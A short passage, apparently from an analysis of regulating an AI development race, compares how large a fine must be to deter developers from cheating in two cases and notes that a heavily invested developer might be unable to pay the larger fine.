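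If the regulator catches one cheat in ten, a fine of 6 is enough to deter cheating in the first case. In the second case, the fine would have to be 490, nearly five times the value of the prize. A developer that had spent heavily on the race might be unable to pay it.
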